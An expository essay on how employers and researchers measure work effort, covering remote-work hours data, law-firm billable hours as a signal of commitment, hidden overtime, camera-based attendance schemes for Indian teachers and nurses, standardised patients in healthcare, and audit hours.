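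To find out why, the researchers obtained more detailed records for 914 of the employees from a Microsoft program that tracks meetings, calls and emails. Weekly time in meetings and calls rose by 0.7 to 1.3 hours, while time in uninterrupted blocks of at least two hours fell by 1.4 to 2.7 hours, from about 34. Employees who had dealt with many colleagues before the move added 6.0 hours to their working week, while those with fewer contacts added 3.5. This suggests that coordination took more time at a distance, and that employees worked longer to reach the same targets. Here lower output per hour led to longer hours, whereas among the munition workers long hours reduced output per hour.

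Gibbs and colleagues also tested several other explanations:

- **False hours.** Employees might have inflated the count, but Sapience required continuous use of the keyboard or mouse in a work program. Microsoft's records, which most employees did not know about, also showed longer hours.
- **Unrecorded office time.** Sapience would have missed a spontaneous conversation in the office but counted the same conversation online. However, the time between the start and end of the working day also grew, from 7.6 hours to 9.2.
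- **Lockdown.** With restaurants and cinemas closed, people might have worked more for lack of anything else to do. Output should then have risen along with hours, and it did not.
- **Commuting.** Employees with long commutes had more time to gain from staying at home, but they did not increase their hours significantly more than others.
- **Children.** Parents added about 0.3 hours a day more than employees without children, who still added 1.4.

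These tests leave some doubt. Everyone started working from home in the same month, so there was no comparable group still in the office. Supervisors had tended to give better ratings to people with more recorded hours, so a few employees may have stayed active to impress a supervisor. The output measure is also weak, because most people finished at exactly 100 percent of target, which suggests that many stopped once they reached it. Output could then stay flat whether the extra hours were necessary or the same tasks had expanded to fill a longer day.

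Hours in the Sapience figures rose 39 percent without a large increase in finished work, so a manager who watched only those figures might have overestimated output. Employees may well have been working harder than before, though, if they had to struggle through interruptions to meet an unchanged target. In jobs like these, where employees organise their own day and depend on one another, a rise in hours can mean either more work or more obstacles.

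The measured rise also depended on the program used. Microsoft's program counted short breaks between emails and recorded an average week of 45 hours before the move and 49 after, an increase of 10 percent. Sapience's daily figures correspond to about 25 hours in a five-day week before the move and 35 after. The smaller group was broadly similar to the rest of the staff, so most of the difference between the two measures probably comes from what each program counted as work.

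## Long hours as a sign of commitment in law firms and consultancies

Employers in factories and call centres cared about hours because of what people produced in them, but law firms and consultancies also treat long hours as evidence of character. When a junior lawyer stays until midnight, the partners who own the firm get an evening's extra work and also learn that she is willing to do it. Economists call her late night a costly signal, an action from which observers can infer commitment because someone without it would find the action too burdensome. How much the partners can infer depends on whether a less willing lawyer would also stay.

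### Why partners promote on hours

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, argue that the way partners share profits leads large law firms to demand inefficiently long hours from associates, the junior lawyers who hope to become partners. In a firm with ten equal partners, one who brings in an extra $1,000 keeps only $100. Each partner is therefore tempted to work less and would like colleagues who work hard despite this incentive. Partners also sell their shares to the next generation when they retire, and productive lawyers will pay more for them.

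A firm's partners do not know how much an associate minds long hours. Asking her would be useless, because anyone who hoped for a partnership would claim to love the work. The partners look instead at her billable hours, the time that the firm can charge to clients, because someone who minds long hours less will tend to work more of them for the same reward.

A problem arises when associates who prefer shorter hours have a reason to imitate those who prefer longer ones. Suppose the best week is 50 hours for a keen associate and 40 for a reluctant one, where the best week is the point at which one more hour would cost the associate as much as it is worth to the firm. If either associate works longer than that, it costs her $100 a year times the square of the extra weekly hours. A future partnership among keen lawyers is worth $40,000 to either of them for each year she spends as an associate.

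If the firm requires 50 hours, a reluctant associate loses $10,000 a year by working them but gains $40,000, so she joins. At 55 hours she loses $22,500 and still joins. At 60 hours her loss reaches $40,000, and she no longer gains by imitating the keen associates. The keen associates then work ten hours a week more than they would like, which costs each of them $10,000 a year, only to keep reluctant ones out. If the partners could see who was keen, both they and the keen associates would prefer 50 hours.

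*Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017) describes the original model's outcome as a separating equilibrium, in which lawyers with the same dislike of long hours end up in the same firms. The threat of imitation raises hours even though nobody imitates successfully. In the simplified example only the keen firm's hours are too long, but in the full model associates in every firm work too much. Partners work too little, because they share the returns on their effort.

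The 60-hour week identifies keen associates but reveals little about how carefully they work. The ten extra hours may not add much output, since output per hour tends to fall in long weeks. The hours required also depend on how much a partnership is worth. If its value rose to $62,500 a year, the firm would have to require 65 hours to keep out the same reluctant associates, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that the firm's lawyers had become more dedicated.

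Something similar may have happened in the United States between 1979 and 2002, when working more than 50 hours a week became 14.4 percent more common among highly educated, highly paid salaried men. Kuhn and Lozano, cited in Kőszegi and Li's *Drive and Talent*, attribute the rise to a growing reward in future earnings for working more than 40 hours.

### What lawyers said about promotion

Landers and colleagues also surveyed lawyers. Bleakley (1997) reports in *Rat Race* that partners considered the quality of an associate's work most important for promotion, followed by willingness to work hard. But no partner has good information about every associate, and groups within a firm often campaign for their favourites, so partners look for something objective. About a third of partners regarded hours as a very important indicator of quality. Associates also considered hours an important indicator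 of quality, and ranked them as the most important factor in promotion.

Long hours in the past are reasonable evidence that someone will work long hours again. They are much weaker evidence of the quality of that person's work, because a slow lawyer can bill as many hours as a good one. An associate who believes that hours decide her promotion has a reason to add hours at the expense of care, even though the partners say they value quality more.

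Kőszegi and Li point out that law firms usually had no explicit hours requirement, and that those with one expected associates to work much more than it specified. An associate who doesn't know how many hours are enough can be sure of looking willing only by working more than the others.

These answers fit the model, but they show what lawyers believed about promotion, not whether hours were too long. A better test is whether associates would accept less pay for shorter hours. An associate who asks her own firm for a shorter week reveals that she minds long hours, so she may keep quiet even if she would happily make that trade. She has less reason to hide her preference in a questionnaire from outside the firm.

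In November 2006 the American Bar Association's magazine asked associates online whether they would accept lower pay in exchange for lower billable-hour requirements. Of the 2,377 who answered all or part of the survey, 84.2 percent said they would, according to Above the Law's *A Question for Biglaw Associates* (2007). The poll was unscientific, and overworked associates had more reason to answer it than contented ones. The result also doesn't show how much pay they would give up.

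Even a better poll could not show that imitation causes the long hours. In ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, Peter Zeughauser, who advises law firms on profits, says that firms make their profit on the additional hours. If an associate's salary is fixed, the partners keep what clients pay for her extra hours, so they might demand a long week even if they could see how committed she was. More recent figures are also less bleak. Bloomberg Law's *Associates Feel Market Swings as Partners' Paydays Soar* (2026) reports that nearly three in four associates were at least somewhat satisfied with their jobs in 2025, although pressure to bill hours remained high.

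### Consultants who only appeared to work all hours

In the model, an associate can look like a hard worker only by working long hours. *Embracing, Passing, Revealing, and the Ideal Worker Image* (Reid, 2015) studied a consulting firm where some people found an easier way to look like one. The firm expected consultants to put work before everything else, and Boston University's *How Some Men in Business “Pass” as Ideal Workers* lists 80-hour weeks and travel at very short notice among the firm's demands. Reid used 115 interviews, performance evaluations and data on who left the firm.

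Some consultants embraced these expectations easily. Others departed from them but passed, meaning that people at the firm still believed they were fully devoted. A third group revealed that they did not meet the ideal, for example by openly asking for a reduced schedule. Both men and women departed from the ideal, but men were more likely to pass. Most of the men did not live up to it, and the results suggest that the firm sometimes valued men who did not.

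Consultants who openly asked for a change of schedule risked being stigmatized. De Laat's research brief on the study, *How men pass as the ideal worker*, recommends offering formal schedule changes to everyone, partly to remove the stigma of a policy that people associate only with working mothers. Two consultants who both work 55 hours a week could therefore have different reputations because one of them formally asked for a change of schedule.

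Managers who took these men for fully devoted colleagues did not know accurately how many hours they worked. It is less clear whether the managers could judge the men's effort. The men may have done equally good work in less time, so longer hours would have added little. Or the managers may have been unable to judge the work and relied on an impression of devotion. Interviews at one firm cannot settle this, particularly since people who admit to working less than the firm expects may also misjudge their own hours.

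The consultants also presented themselves differently to different people within the firm, so a manager and a teammate might give an outsider different answers about someone's hours. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Heaphy and Trefalt, 2024), a study of 44 consultants at a prominent firm, describes how they used their relationships with colleagues to get help limiting their work without attracting stigma. Colleagues who help in this way presumably know things about a consultant's week that the firm's management does not.

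### Why people hide overtime

Consultants who pass seem to work more than they do, but people also have reasons to understate their hours. A lawyer who spends 14 hours on research that a colleague would finish in 9 may record 9, because the true figure would make her look slow. *Hidden Overtime* (Alasalmi, Goldlücke and Jordan, 2023) models this behaviour. In the model, a skilled employee finishes a task in regular hours, while an unskilled one needs overtime. The employer sees whether the task is finished but not how skilled the employee is, and may not see the overtime.

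The employee wants to appear skilled. Suppose that half of all employees are skilled, that appearing skilled rather than unskilled is worth $1,000 to any of them, and that the employer has an 80 percent chance of missing the overtime. If everyone hides overtime, an employee who finishes the task without reporting any looks average, halfway between skilled and unskilled. Hiding is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $400, to an unskilled employee. She gives up her overtime pay by hiding, so she does it only if

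sνpΔ ≥ w + l.

Here sΔ is the value of appearing skilled, ν the chance that the employer fails to notice the overtime, p the share of skilled employees, w the overtime pay and l the cost of falsifying the record. If falsifying costs nothing, hidden overtime can persist as long as overtime pay is at most $400.

Once overtime pay reaches $400, skilled employees can also finish on time and claim overtime anyway. Everyone would report honestly only if overtime paid exactly $800. When all reports are honest, admitting to overtime marks an employee as unskilled, which costs her 0.8 × $1,000, or $800. With lower pay, unskilled employees would start hiding overtime, and with higher pay, skilled employees would start inventing it. A timesheet can therefore understate or overstate the hours worked, depending on how much overtime pays.

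Alasalmi and colleagues cite surveys in which 89 percent of tax professionals, 71 percent of accountants and many auditors admitted under-reporting their hours. These percentages do not show how much time went unreported. Some people may also deceive themselves, since someone who forgets how long a task took can keep believing she is quick.

An employer may have little reason to stop employees from under-reporting their hours. An employee who cares strongly about looking skilled will work overtime to protect her image, and the best contract for the employer then leaves at least some of that overtime hidden. The employer does not gain if the overtime is worth less than the extra pay she would need to accept it, because she foresees the overtime and demands that pay before she takes the job. Requiring people to log on to a system before they can work makes under-reporting harder, although the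 system still counts unreported breaks as work.

An ambitious lawyer thus wants to look hardworking over the year and quick on each task. Kőszegi and Li find that the balance between these aims shifts during a career. Early on, long hours show that she is driven, which raises her pay because the employer expects her to keep working hard. Later, an employer who learns that she is driven attributes more of her past results to hard work and less to talent. In their model, an employer therefore gets the most effort by observing hours early in a career but not late.

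Pay among established partners is consistent with this. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* describes a survey of more than 1,700 partners in which billable hours alone had no statistically clear link with higher pay. Pay was most closely linked with how much business a partner brought in and the rates they charged. A simpler explanation is that a new client is worth more to a firm than another hour of a partner's time.

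### Whether hours identify future partners

The main argument for promoting on hours is that a firm has to choose its partners before it knows how good all their work is. A badly drafted contract may do no harm until a dispute ten years later. Willingness to work long hours is visible within months, and it matters in a partnership where members each keep only a small part of what they earn for the firm.

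The labour market also rewards long hours. Gicheva (2013), in *Working Long Hours and Early Career Outcomes in the High-End Labor Market*, used surveys that followed Americans over several years, including people who had registered for the business-school admission test. Among those who worked more than 47 hours a week, working five extra hours was associated with hourly wage growth about one percentage point higher per year, which would add up to roughly 10 percent over ten years. She found no such relationship at shorter hours. She explains the pattern with a model in which people learn by working and employers already know who dislikes long hours, so the faster wage growth is not evidence that employers learn anything about workers from their hours.

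Whether recorded hours can still separate keen associates from reluctant ones depends on who exaggerates. In the 60-hour firm, suppose a reluctant associate can overstate her hours by ten. She can then meet the standard by working 50 hours, which costs her $10,000, and collect a prize worth $40,000. The firm can keep her out by raising the standard to 70. If the keen associates also exaggerate by ten hours, they still work 60 and record 70. If they report honestly, the 70-hour standard costs them $40,000 a year, the whole value of the prize. If reluctant associates could exaggerate by more than ten hours while keen ones stayed honest, no standard would attract the keen ones and keep the reluctant ones out.

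Hours can therefore still identify willing people if everyone can exaggerate equally easily, much as the Graduate Record Exam can still rank applicants despite coaching. At the firm Reid studied, men passed as devoted more often than women, so exaggeration was not equally easy. A promotion committee there that looked for devotion would have partly selected people for their ability to appear devoted. Law firms have some protection against exaggerated hours because clients pay for recorded hours and may object to an implausible bill.

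Barlevy and Neal defend heavy workloads on different grounds. In their model, nobody knows at the start whether a new associate has the talent to be a partner, including the associate herself, and each task she performs helps to reveal it. If the partners had a 3 percent chance of finding out from each case, they would know about 60 percent of associates' talent after 30 cases and about 75 percent after 45. The extra work is worthwhile if good partners are far more productive than lawyers who are merely competent. The model would also explain why firms dismiss competent associates, since they can give those places to newcomers whose talent is still unknown.

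As evidence, they show that lawyers with about ten years' experience who leave private law firms, or leave the partnership track within them, cut their hours significantly even though their hourly pay often rises. This would happen if the long hours were an audition for partnership that had ended. It would also happen if the hours were a signal, because a lawyer who is no longer competing for partnership doesn't need to impress the partners.

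An associate cannot pass this kind of audition by exaggerating her hours, because the evidence comes from the tasks themselves. But someone has to judge how well she did them, and the partners in the 1996 survey relied on hours partly because they found the quality of work hard to judge.

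## Attendance and care: teachers, nurses and doctors

Law firms count hours to choose among people who already work a great deal, but in many village schools and clinics in India, the teacher or nurse often does not come to work. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2010), in *Incentives Work*, cite a national survey that found 24 percent of Indian teachers absent during normal school hours. Attendance is only the time part of effort, but teachers have to be present to teach.

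### Cameras in village schools

Seva Mandir, a charity in Rajasthan, runs small village schools for children who might not otherwise attend school. Each school has a single teacher and about 20 pupils, so it closes when the teacher is absent. The charity had scolded absent teachers and threatened to dismiss them, with little effect. In September 2003 it gave cameras to the teachers of 57 randomly selected schools and kept another 56 schools as a comparison.

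A pupil photographed the teacher and the other children at the start and end of each day. The camera stamped the date and time on each picture, and a seal on its controls would have shown any tampering. A day counted only if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children.

Teachers in the comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month, about $23. A teacher with a camera earned

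500 + 50 × max(0, d − 10)

rupees, where d is the number of days that counted, including holidays and training days. Ten days or fewer brought 500 rupees, 20 days brought the old salary of 1,000, and 26 days brought 1,300.

Duflo and colleagues judged the scheme by unannounced visits rather than by the photographs. A separate team visited every school about once a month, and teachers knew that Seva Mandir would not see its findings. Over 30 months, the absence rate was 21 percent among teachers with cameras and 42 percent among the others. Almost a quarter of the comparison teachers were absent for more than half of the visits, while every teacher with a camera was present for at least half. Attendance rose most among teachers who had done badly in a skills test, and it caught up with that of their better-qualified colleagues.

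The visits also showed how often teachers cheated. The researchers could compare a visit with the same day's photographs in 1,337 cases, and the two agreed in 80 percent of them. In most of the rest, 13 percent of all cases, the visitors found the school open but the day did not count, often because the photographs were less than five hours apart. In the other 88 cases, or 7 percent, the visitors found the school closed but the photographs were valid. In 54 of these, the teacher had apparently left in the middle of the day and come back to take the closing picture.

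Paying teachers for attendance could have backfired if they had made up for the extra days by doing less in class. When the visitors found a school open, they noted whether the teacher was in the classroom, had used the blackboard and was talking to the children. Teachers with cameras did these things as often as teachers without them. If the teachers most inclined to stay away also teach least when they do come, the cameras would have brought more of their classes into the sample, which may have biased the comparison against the scheme. The measures are crude, though, since a teacher can talk to children without teaching them much.

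The likely explanation is that these teachers found it hard to come to school but easy to teach once they were there. Interviews with 15 of them showed that they spent little time preparing and repeated the same kinds of reading and arithmetic exercises every day. One chose the day's activities while walking to school. Coming to school more often did not make careful teaching much harder, so the bonus reduced it very little.

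Test scores are a better check on teaching than a brief look into the classroom. Pupils in both groups were about equally likely to attend when their school was open, but the camera schools were open more often, so their pupils received roughly 30 percent more days of teaching. After a year, these pupils scored 0.17 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to about the 57th percentile of the comparison group. The difference is statistically significant only after adjusting for pupils' scores before the scheme began. By February 2006, 26 percent of pupils in the camera schools had moved on to government schools, compared with 16 percent in the other schools. Government schools admit only children who pass an exam or satisfy a government teacher.

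The same data show that measuring attendance from only a few visits can make it look much less important than it is. By the time of a test in April 2004, the visitors had been to each school only a few times. When Duflo and colleagues measured attendance in the camera schools by those visits, they estimated that pupils whose teacher always came would score 0.39 standard deviations higher than pupils whose teacher never came. The cameras' daily records for the same schools gave an estimate of 0.87. A teacher who misses one day in five may happen to be away on two of the three days when someone visits, and such errors weaken the measured relationship between attendance and test scores. By September, after more visits, the two methods gave similar answers.

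### Money or monitoring

The cameras brought both daily records and a new pay rule, and either could have changed the teachers' behaviour. Seva Mandir could not run separate experiments on each, but the pay rule's monthly count made it possible to distinguish their effects. A teacher who has been ill might have worked only five days by the 21st day of a 26-day month. Even if she works every remaining day, she cannot pass ten, so those days earn her nothing extra. The count starts again on the first day of the next month, so if money matters, her attendance should jump that day.

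In one of the estimates, attendance jumped by 46 percentage points at the start of the new month among teachers who had not passed ten days in the previous month, but it did not jump among those who had. Fear of a reprimand is unlikely to explain this pattern, because a teacher who has missed most of the month has the most reason to worry about the charity's opinion of her.

Duflo and colleagues built a model of teachers' daily decisions, using only the records from camera schools. When they set the bonus to zero, the model predicted attendance close to what visitors had found in the comparison schools, so the daily record alone seems to have added little. The model also suggests that Seva Mandir could have obtained the same average attendance for 22 percent less by paying 75 rupees for each day beyond the 21st. Nobody has tried this, and it would leave more teachers in the position of the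 one who was ill, with no financial reason to come in for the rest of the month.

### Time stamps in government clinics

Seva Mandir then persuaded the local government to try something similar with nurses in small public clinics in the same district. An earlier survey had found these clinics closed 56 percent of the time, and the nurse was on duty somewhere nearby in only 12 percent of those cases. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) describe the result of the attempt in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*.

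On Mondays, when a new district rule required every nurse to be at her clinic, Seva Mandir monitored the nurses at 33 single-nurse clinics and used 39 others for comparison. At 16 clinics with two nurses, it monitored the additional nurse, who had a one-year contract, on three days a week, and used 12 other two-nurse clinics for comparison. Three times a day, each monitored nurse had to sign a register fixed to the clinic wall and stamp it with a locked machine that printed the date and time.

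The penalties were severe on paper. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and if she did so again in a second month, the government would suspend her. She could claim an exempt day if she had to attend a meeting, conduct a survey or give vaccinations, and her supervisor at a larger health centre was supposed to verify the claim.

Unannounced visits again provided an independent check. From May to October 2006, visitors found 59 percent of the monitored nurses in single-nurse clinics present on Mondays, against 30 percent of the others. From November to the following June, 43 percent were present in both groups. By July 2007 only about 25 percent of the monitored nurses were present on Mondays, fewer than in the comparison clinics. The early difference is imprecise, because visits to the comparison clinics began only in September,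 but the later decline among monitored nurses is clear. In the clinics with two nurses, monitoring at first raised attendance by about 15 percentage points, but this gain had also disappeared by the end.

The nurses' own registers give a different picture of the same months. In February 2006 they showed additional nurses present all day on about half of the monitored days, absent on almost 20 percent and exempt on about 17 percent. Over time, the days present fell but recorded absences did not rise, because more days were recorded as exempt or as having a faulty machine. The nurses' absences were relabelled as work outside the clinic. A district official who looked only at recorded absences would have seen no deterioration, and hardly any nurse lost pay in the later months.

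Some of the faults were deliberate. Several machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall, and nurses openly told the charity, Seva Mandir, that they would do this. A nurse whose machine had broken did not have to stamp until she received another, and Seva Mandir's staff could give her one only if they found her at the clinic. Banerjee and colleagues tried to check whether the exempt days were genuine, but the supervisors would not share their lists. Official meetings had not increased. The growth in exempt days came from surveys and vaccination work in the villages, where nobody could confirm that the nurse was working.

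### Why the nurses' scheme failed

The table shows the percentage of teachers or nurses whom visitors found at work. The nurses' figures are for Mondays in clinics with one nurse.

| | Monitored | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers, first 30 months | 79 | 58 |
| Teachers, after four years | 72 | 61 |
| Nurses, May to October 2006 | 59 | 30 |
| Nurses, November 2006 to June 2007 | 43 | 43 |

Both schemes worked at first. The teachers' scheme lost some of its effect over four years, while the nurses' scheme lost all of its effect in just over a year.

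The most obvious difference is in who could excuse an absence. Hardly anyone could in the schools, where teachers complained that a day of 4 hours and 55 minutes counted for nothing. Seva Mandir made exceptions mainly for broken cameras, which it replaced after a telephone call. In the clinics, supervisors could accept almost any reason. The nurses pressed health officials to end the scheme, but the idea had come from the head of the district, and it would have been embarrassing to openly cancel a scheme that asked nurses to come only half the time. By granting exemptions, the officials could satisfy the nurses while appearing to follow orders.

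Pay also followed attendance more directly in the schools than in the clinics. Seva Mandir collected the film, counted the days and paid the teachers itself. In the clinics it could only send a list of absences to the health centres, whose staff paid the nurses and decided whether to deduct anything. The nurses' attendance fell after the deductions had largely stopped, even though the time stamps continued. This fits the evidence from the schools that teachers responded to the pay rather than to being monitored.

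Banerjee and colleagues attribute much of the failure to a lack of demand. The number of patients did not rise even while more nurses were coming to work, and visitors who found a clinic open saw fewer than one patient there on average. Most villagers preferred private healers, and many distrusted the nurses, whom they suspected of being interested only in sterilising them. Hardly anyone therefore complained when the nurses again stopped coming. The cameras did not raise pupils' attendance on open days either, so a stronger response from users cannot explain why the teachers' scheme succeeded. But pupils were already coming when the school opened, so they had more lessons when a teacher worked an extra day, while a nurse who worked an extra day mostly had no patients to treat.

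The teachers were on short contracts and had little political influence, while most government nurses had permanent posts. This may have made a difference, but it cannot explain everything, because attendance also collapsed among the additional nurses, who had to renew their contracts every year. The two schemes differed in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each difference contributed.

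*Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre that helped run both experiments, concludes that supervisors with any discretion over incentives will quickly undermine them. One failed scheme is too little evidence for such a general claim. Nurses have to vaccinate children in the villages, and a rule as rigid as the schools' camera rule would have punished them for it. Seva Mandir could do without discretion in the schools because teachers did all their work in one room. Where some of the work happens elsewhere, someone has to decide which absences are legitimate, and it matters whether that person gains anything by being lenient.

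### What doctors know and what they do

Neither experiment measured how well nurses treated their patients. A nurse or doctor can be at work all day and still send a patient home with the wrong medicine. A researcher who finds bad treatment must also work out whether the doctor did not know better or did not try.

Researchers separate the two by testing the same doctor twice. They first send a standardised patient, a healthy person trained to act out the symptoms of a particular illness, to the clinic undercover. *Does high workload reduce the quality of healthcare?*, a study in Senegal, used five cases, including a man with chest pain and a mother describing her 18-month-old child's dysentery. Straight after the consultation, the actor recorded its length and the doctor's questions, examinations and prescriptions. Every doctor sees the same case, and the researchers know the right answer.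 The doctor takes the actor for a real patient and so has no reason to make a special effort.

Some weeks later, researchers visit the doctor again, this time openly, and describe an imaginary patient with the same symptoms. They ask what the doctor would do and record the answers. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* explains that the comparison between these answers and what the doctor did for the actor is known as the know-do gap.

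The gap between what doctors know and what they do is often very large. One standard case is a patient who has had a cough and fever for two to three weeks and may have tuberculosis. Correct management means ordering a chest X-ray or a sputum test, or referring the patient to someone who can. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, village and township doctors managed 81 percent of imaginary cases correctly but only about 36 percent of visits from actors, a gap of 45 percentage points. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that doctors in Delhi ordered an X-ray or sputum test 62 percentage points more often in the knowledge test than in practice.

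The gap should not be attributed entirely to a lack of effort. A doctor can order an X-ray for an imaginary patient at no cost, but a real patient may be unable to pay for one, and the clinic may have no machine. This is a weaker excuse in the tuberculosis case, because a doctor without a machine could still have referred the patient. The doctors also know that the second visit is a test, and may describe what a textbook recommends even if they would never do it.

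Doctors also gave the actors more unnecessary medicines than they had said they would. Laziness can explain a skipped question more easily than an unnecessary prescription. Doctors may prescribe because patients expect to be given something, or because handing over pills is quicker than making a diagnosis.

The gap between what doctors know and what they do seems to grow with knowledge. *Informal Providers*, a review of primary care in South Asia, describes research by Das and Hammer that compared doctors' knowledge with their treatment of real patients. The least knowledgeable doctors did roughly what they knew to do, while the shortfall was larger among the better trained, particularly in the public sector. A diploma is therefore a better guide to a doctor's knowledge than to the care the doctor gives. Training can also raise test scores more than it improves treatment. *Can patients improve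 the quality of care they receive?* notes that training, better supervision and financial incentives have mostly failed to improve care much in poorer countries.

### The same doctors in public and private practice

Some Indian doctors work in a public clinic and also see patients privately. Das, Holla and colleagues (2016), in *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery*, used standardised patients to compare the same doctors in both places. They looked at how long the doctors spent, what questions they asked and whether the treatment was correct. The doctors did better in their private clinics on every measure of quality.

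This is stronger evidence about effort than a comparison between different doctors, because a doctor knows as much medicine in one clinic as in the other. The standardised cases also rule out the possibility that private patients were easier to treat, which leaves the workplace as the explanation. An unhappy private patient can take the fee elsewhere, whereas Das and colleagues found no relationship between public-sector salaries and the quality of care. But a public clinic may also have a longer queue or fewer supplies, and a doctor who hurries because 40 people are waiting is not necessarily working less hard. Doctors who work in both settings might also hold back in the public clinic to encourage patients to come to the private one, in which case the difference would be weaker evidence about salaried doctors in general.

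Private fees partly reward good care. Das and colleagues found that practitioners who charged more completed more of the recommended checklist of questions and examinations and were more likely to treat the patient correctly, but also gave more unnecessary treatments. Patients can see whether a doctor asks questions and hands out medicine, but they have trouble judging whether the medicine is right. Their willingness to pay is therefore also a proxy for the quality of care, and doctors can raise it by handing out useless medicine.

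### Questions asked and correct treatment

A health ministry that cannot afford actors posing as patients might measure how long consultations last or how many checklist items doctors complete. Both measures improved along with the rate of correct treatment when the same doctor moved from a public to a private clinic, so they correctly indicate the direction of change when a doctor is compared with herself.

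Checklists are less reliable for comparing different practitioners. In the study by Das and colleagues, private practitioners, most of whom had no medical qualifications, completed more of the checklist than public ones but recommended the correct treatment equally often. Using the checklist to judge treatment would therefore have wrongly ranked the private practitioners higher.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a practitioner's chance of treating a patient correctly equals their knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by the share of the checklist they complete. A qualified doctor with knowledge of 0.8 who completes half of the checklist treats 40 percent of patients correctly. An unqualified practitioner with knowledge of 0.5 who completes 80 percent of it also treats 40 percent correctly. If the qualified doctor also completed 80 percent of the checklist,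 she would treat 64 percent correctly.

*The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* reports a similar mismatch in diabetes care in rural China, based on 97 visits by standardised patients to village clinics and township health centres. On average, practitioners completed 2.5 of nine essential questions and examinations in the village clinics and 2.9 in the township centres, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But of those who gave a diagnosis, 94 percent in the township centres correctly identified diabetes, compared with 66 percent in the village clinics. A count of essential questions would have missed most of this difference, possibly because the township staff chose better questions or made better use of the answers.

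A correct diagnosis did not guarantee good treatment either. Across both kinds of clinic, 80 percent of the diagnoses were right, but only 34 percent of the treatment plans were fully correct. How well a doctor appears to perform therefore depends a good deal on whether an observer counts questions, diagnoses or treatments. The Senegal study measured treatment as well as effort because a patient's outcome depends on whether the treatment is appropriate.

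Checklists, like school tests, would probably become less informative if ministries rewarded doctors for completing them, because a doctor could read out every question without listening to the answers.

### When an observer arrives

Most health inspectors observe openly. Leonard and Masatu found that doctors in Tanzania gave better care when an observer arrived, but the quality then gradually fell back.

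The rise is useful evidence about the know-do gap. An observer adds no equipment or medical knowledge, so if care improves, the doctor must already have been able to do better, at least for a while. The later decline suggests that doctors either get used to an observer whose presence has few consequences or cannot keep up the extra effort. These explanations are hard to tell apart by watching. If doctors get used to the observer, an inspector with power over their pay might keep standards up for longer. If they get tired, care would decline even under a strict inspector.

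An announced inspection therefore measures what a doctor can do for a short time when someone is watching. In an invented example, a doctor normally completes 40 percent of a checklist. She completes 60 percent for the first patient after an inspector arrives, then two points less with each patient until she is back at 40. An inspector who stays for five patients will record an average of 56 percent, while one who stays for 30 will record just under 44 percent, much closer to her normal level. The longer visit also allows the inspector to compare the first patients with the last, and a steep decline suggests that the early figures were too high.

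Being watched is also unlikely to improve every doctor's work equally, so inspections can mislead even when their only purpose is to rank clinics. A doctor with a large know-do gap can improve much more than one who already does everything she knows, so inspection would make the two look more alike than they are. Advance notice makes this worse, since a clinic that knows the date can also call in absent staff and borrow equipment.

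When doctors are observed, bad results are more trustworthy than good ones, because few doctors would treat patients worse than usual in front of an inspector. *Can patients improve the quality of care they receive?* reports that doctors in Tanzania still fell short of the best they could have done when a peer watched them. If being watched improved their work, they would have fallen further short on an ordinary day.

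Unannounced visits avoid some of these problems. In the village schools, the visitors recorded things they could see at once, such as writing on the blackboard, before the teacher had time to react. Standardised patients go further because the doctor never learns which patient was the actor. But an actor who describes a cough cannot also produce an abnormal X-ray, so this method works best for a first consultation about an illness that a doctor should recognise from the patient's account. It reveals much less about how well the doctor looks after a diabetic patient over ten years.

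## Audit hours as a measure of how carefully accounts are checked

Researchers can test how carefully doctors work by sending them healthy actors posing as patients, but testing auditors with an invented company would be much harder. An auditor is an outside accountant who tests a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on them. Investors see the opinion but not the tests. A clean opinion, which reports no serious problem, reads the same whether the auditor traced 200 invoices to actual deliveries or looked at ten.

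Errors that surface later are only a rough guide to the auditor's care. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) defines quality by how free the audited accounts are of material misstatements, or errors large enough to matter to investors. Auditors promise only reasonable assurance because finding every error would cost too much, so even a careful auditor may miss one. A careless auditor may also approve accounts that happened to be correct.

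### Hours and fees

Researchers and regulators use what goes into an audit, such as the hours, the seniority of the staff and the fee, to judge how carefully the accounts were checked. American companies publish the fee, but audit firms keep the hours for each audit confidential. *The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality* (Kim and Jeong, 2022) reports that only Korea and Greece disclose hours.

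An audit fee depends on the hourly rate as well as the number of hours, so fees and hours can move in opposite directions. After Greece introduced new corporate governance rules, audit fees rose without a matching rise in hours. *Mandatory Corporate Governance Rules and Auditor Behavior* suggests that auditors may have charged more for bearing risk. In the United States, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, found that fees rise and hours fall the longer the same partner stays in charge of a client's audit. They found no evidence that the audits get worse, perhaps because the partner learns where to look. A change in fees or hours therefore does not necessarily mean a change in quality.

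### Earnings management in Greece

Caramanis and Lennox (2008), in *Audit effort and earnings management*, examined 9,738 Greek audits from 1994 to 2002. They compared the hours auditors worked with signs that managers had overstated profits.

Their main sign was abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that has not arrived as cash, such as a December sale that the customer will pay for in March. They require judgement, so a manager can inflate profit by, say, assuming that every customer will pay. Suppose a company with assets of $100 million reports a profit of $8 million but took in only $3 million in cash from its operations. Its accruals are $5 million, or 5 percent of assets. If its sales growth and equipment would normally imply accruals of 2 percent, the other 3 percent are abnormal and may reflect either manipulation or just an unusual year.

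Caramanis and Lennox found that when auditors worked fewer hours, abnormal accruals were more often positive than negative, and the positive ones were larger. Companies were also more likely to push their earnings up just enough to avoid reporting a loss. They concluded that low audit effort lets managers report aggressively high earnings.

Audit hours are hard to interpret because auditors spend more of them on risky clients, which need more checking, just as more dangerous AI models need longer testing. In the invented example below, an auditor finds half of all serious errors in 500 hours and three quarters in 1,000.

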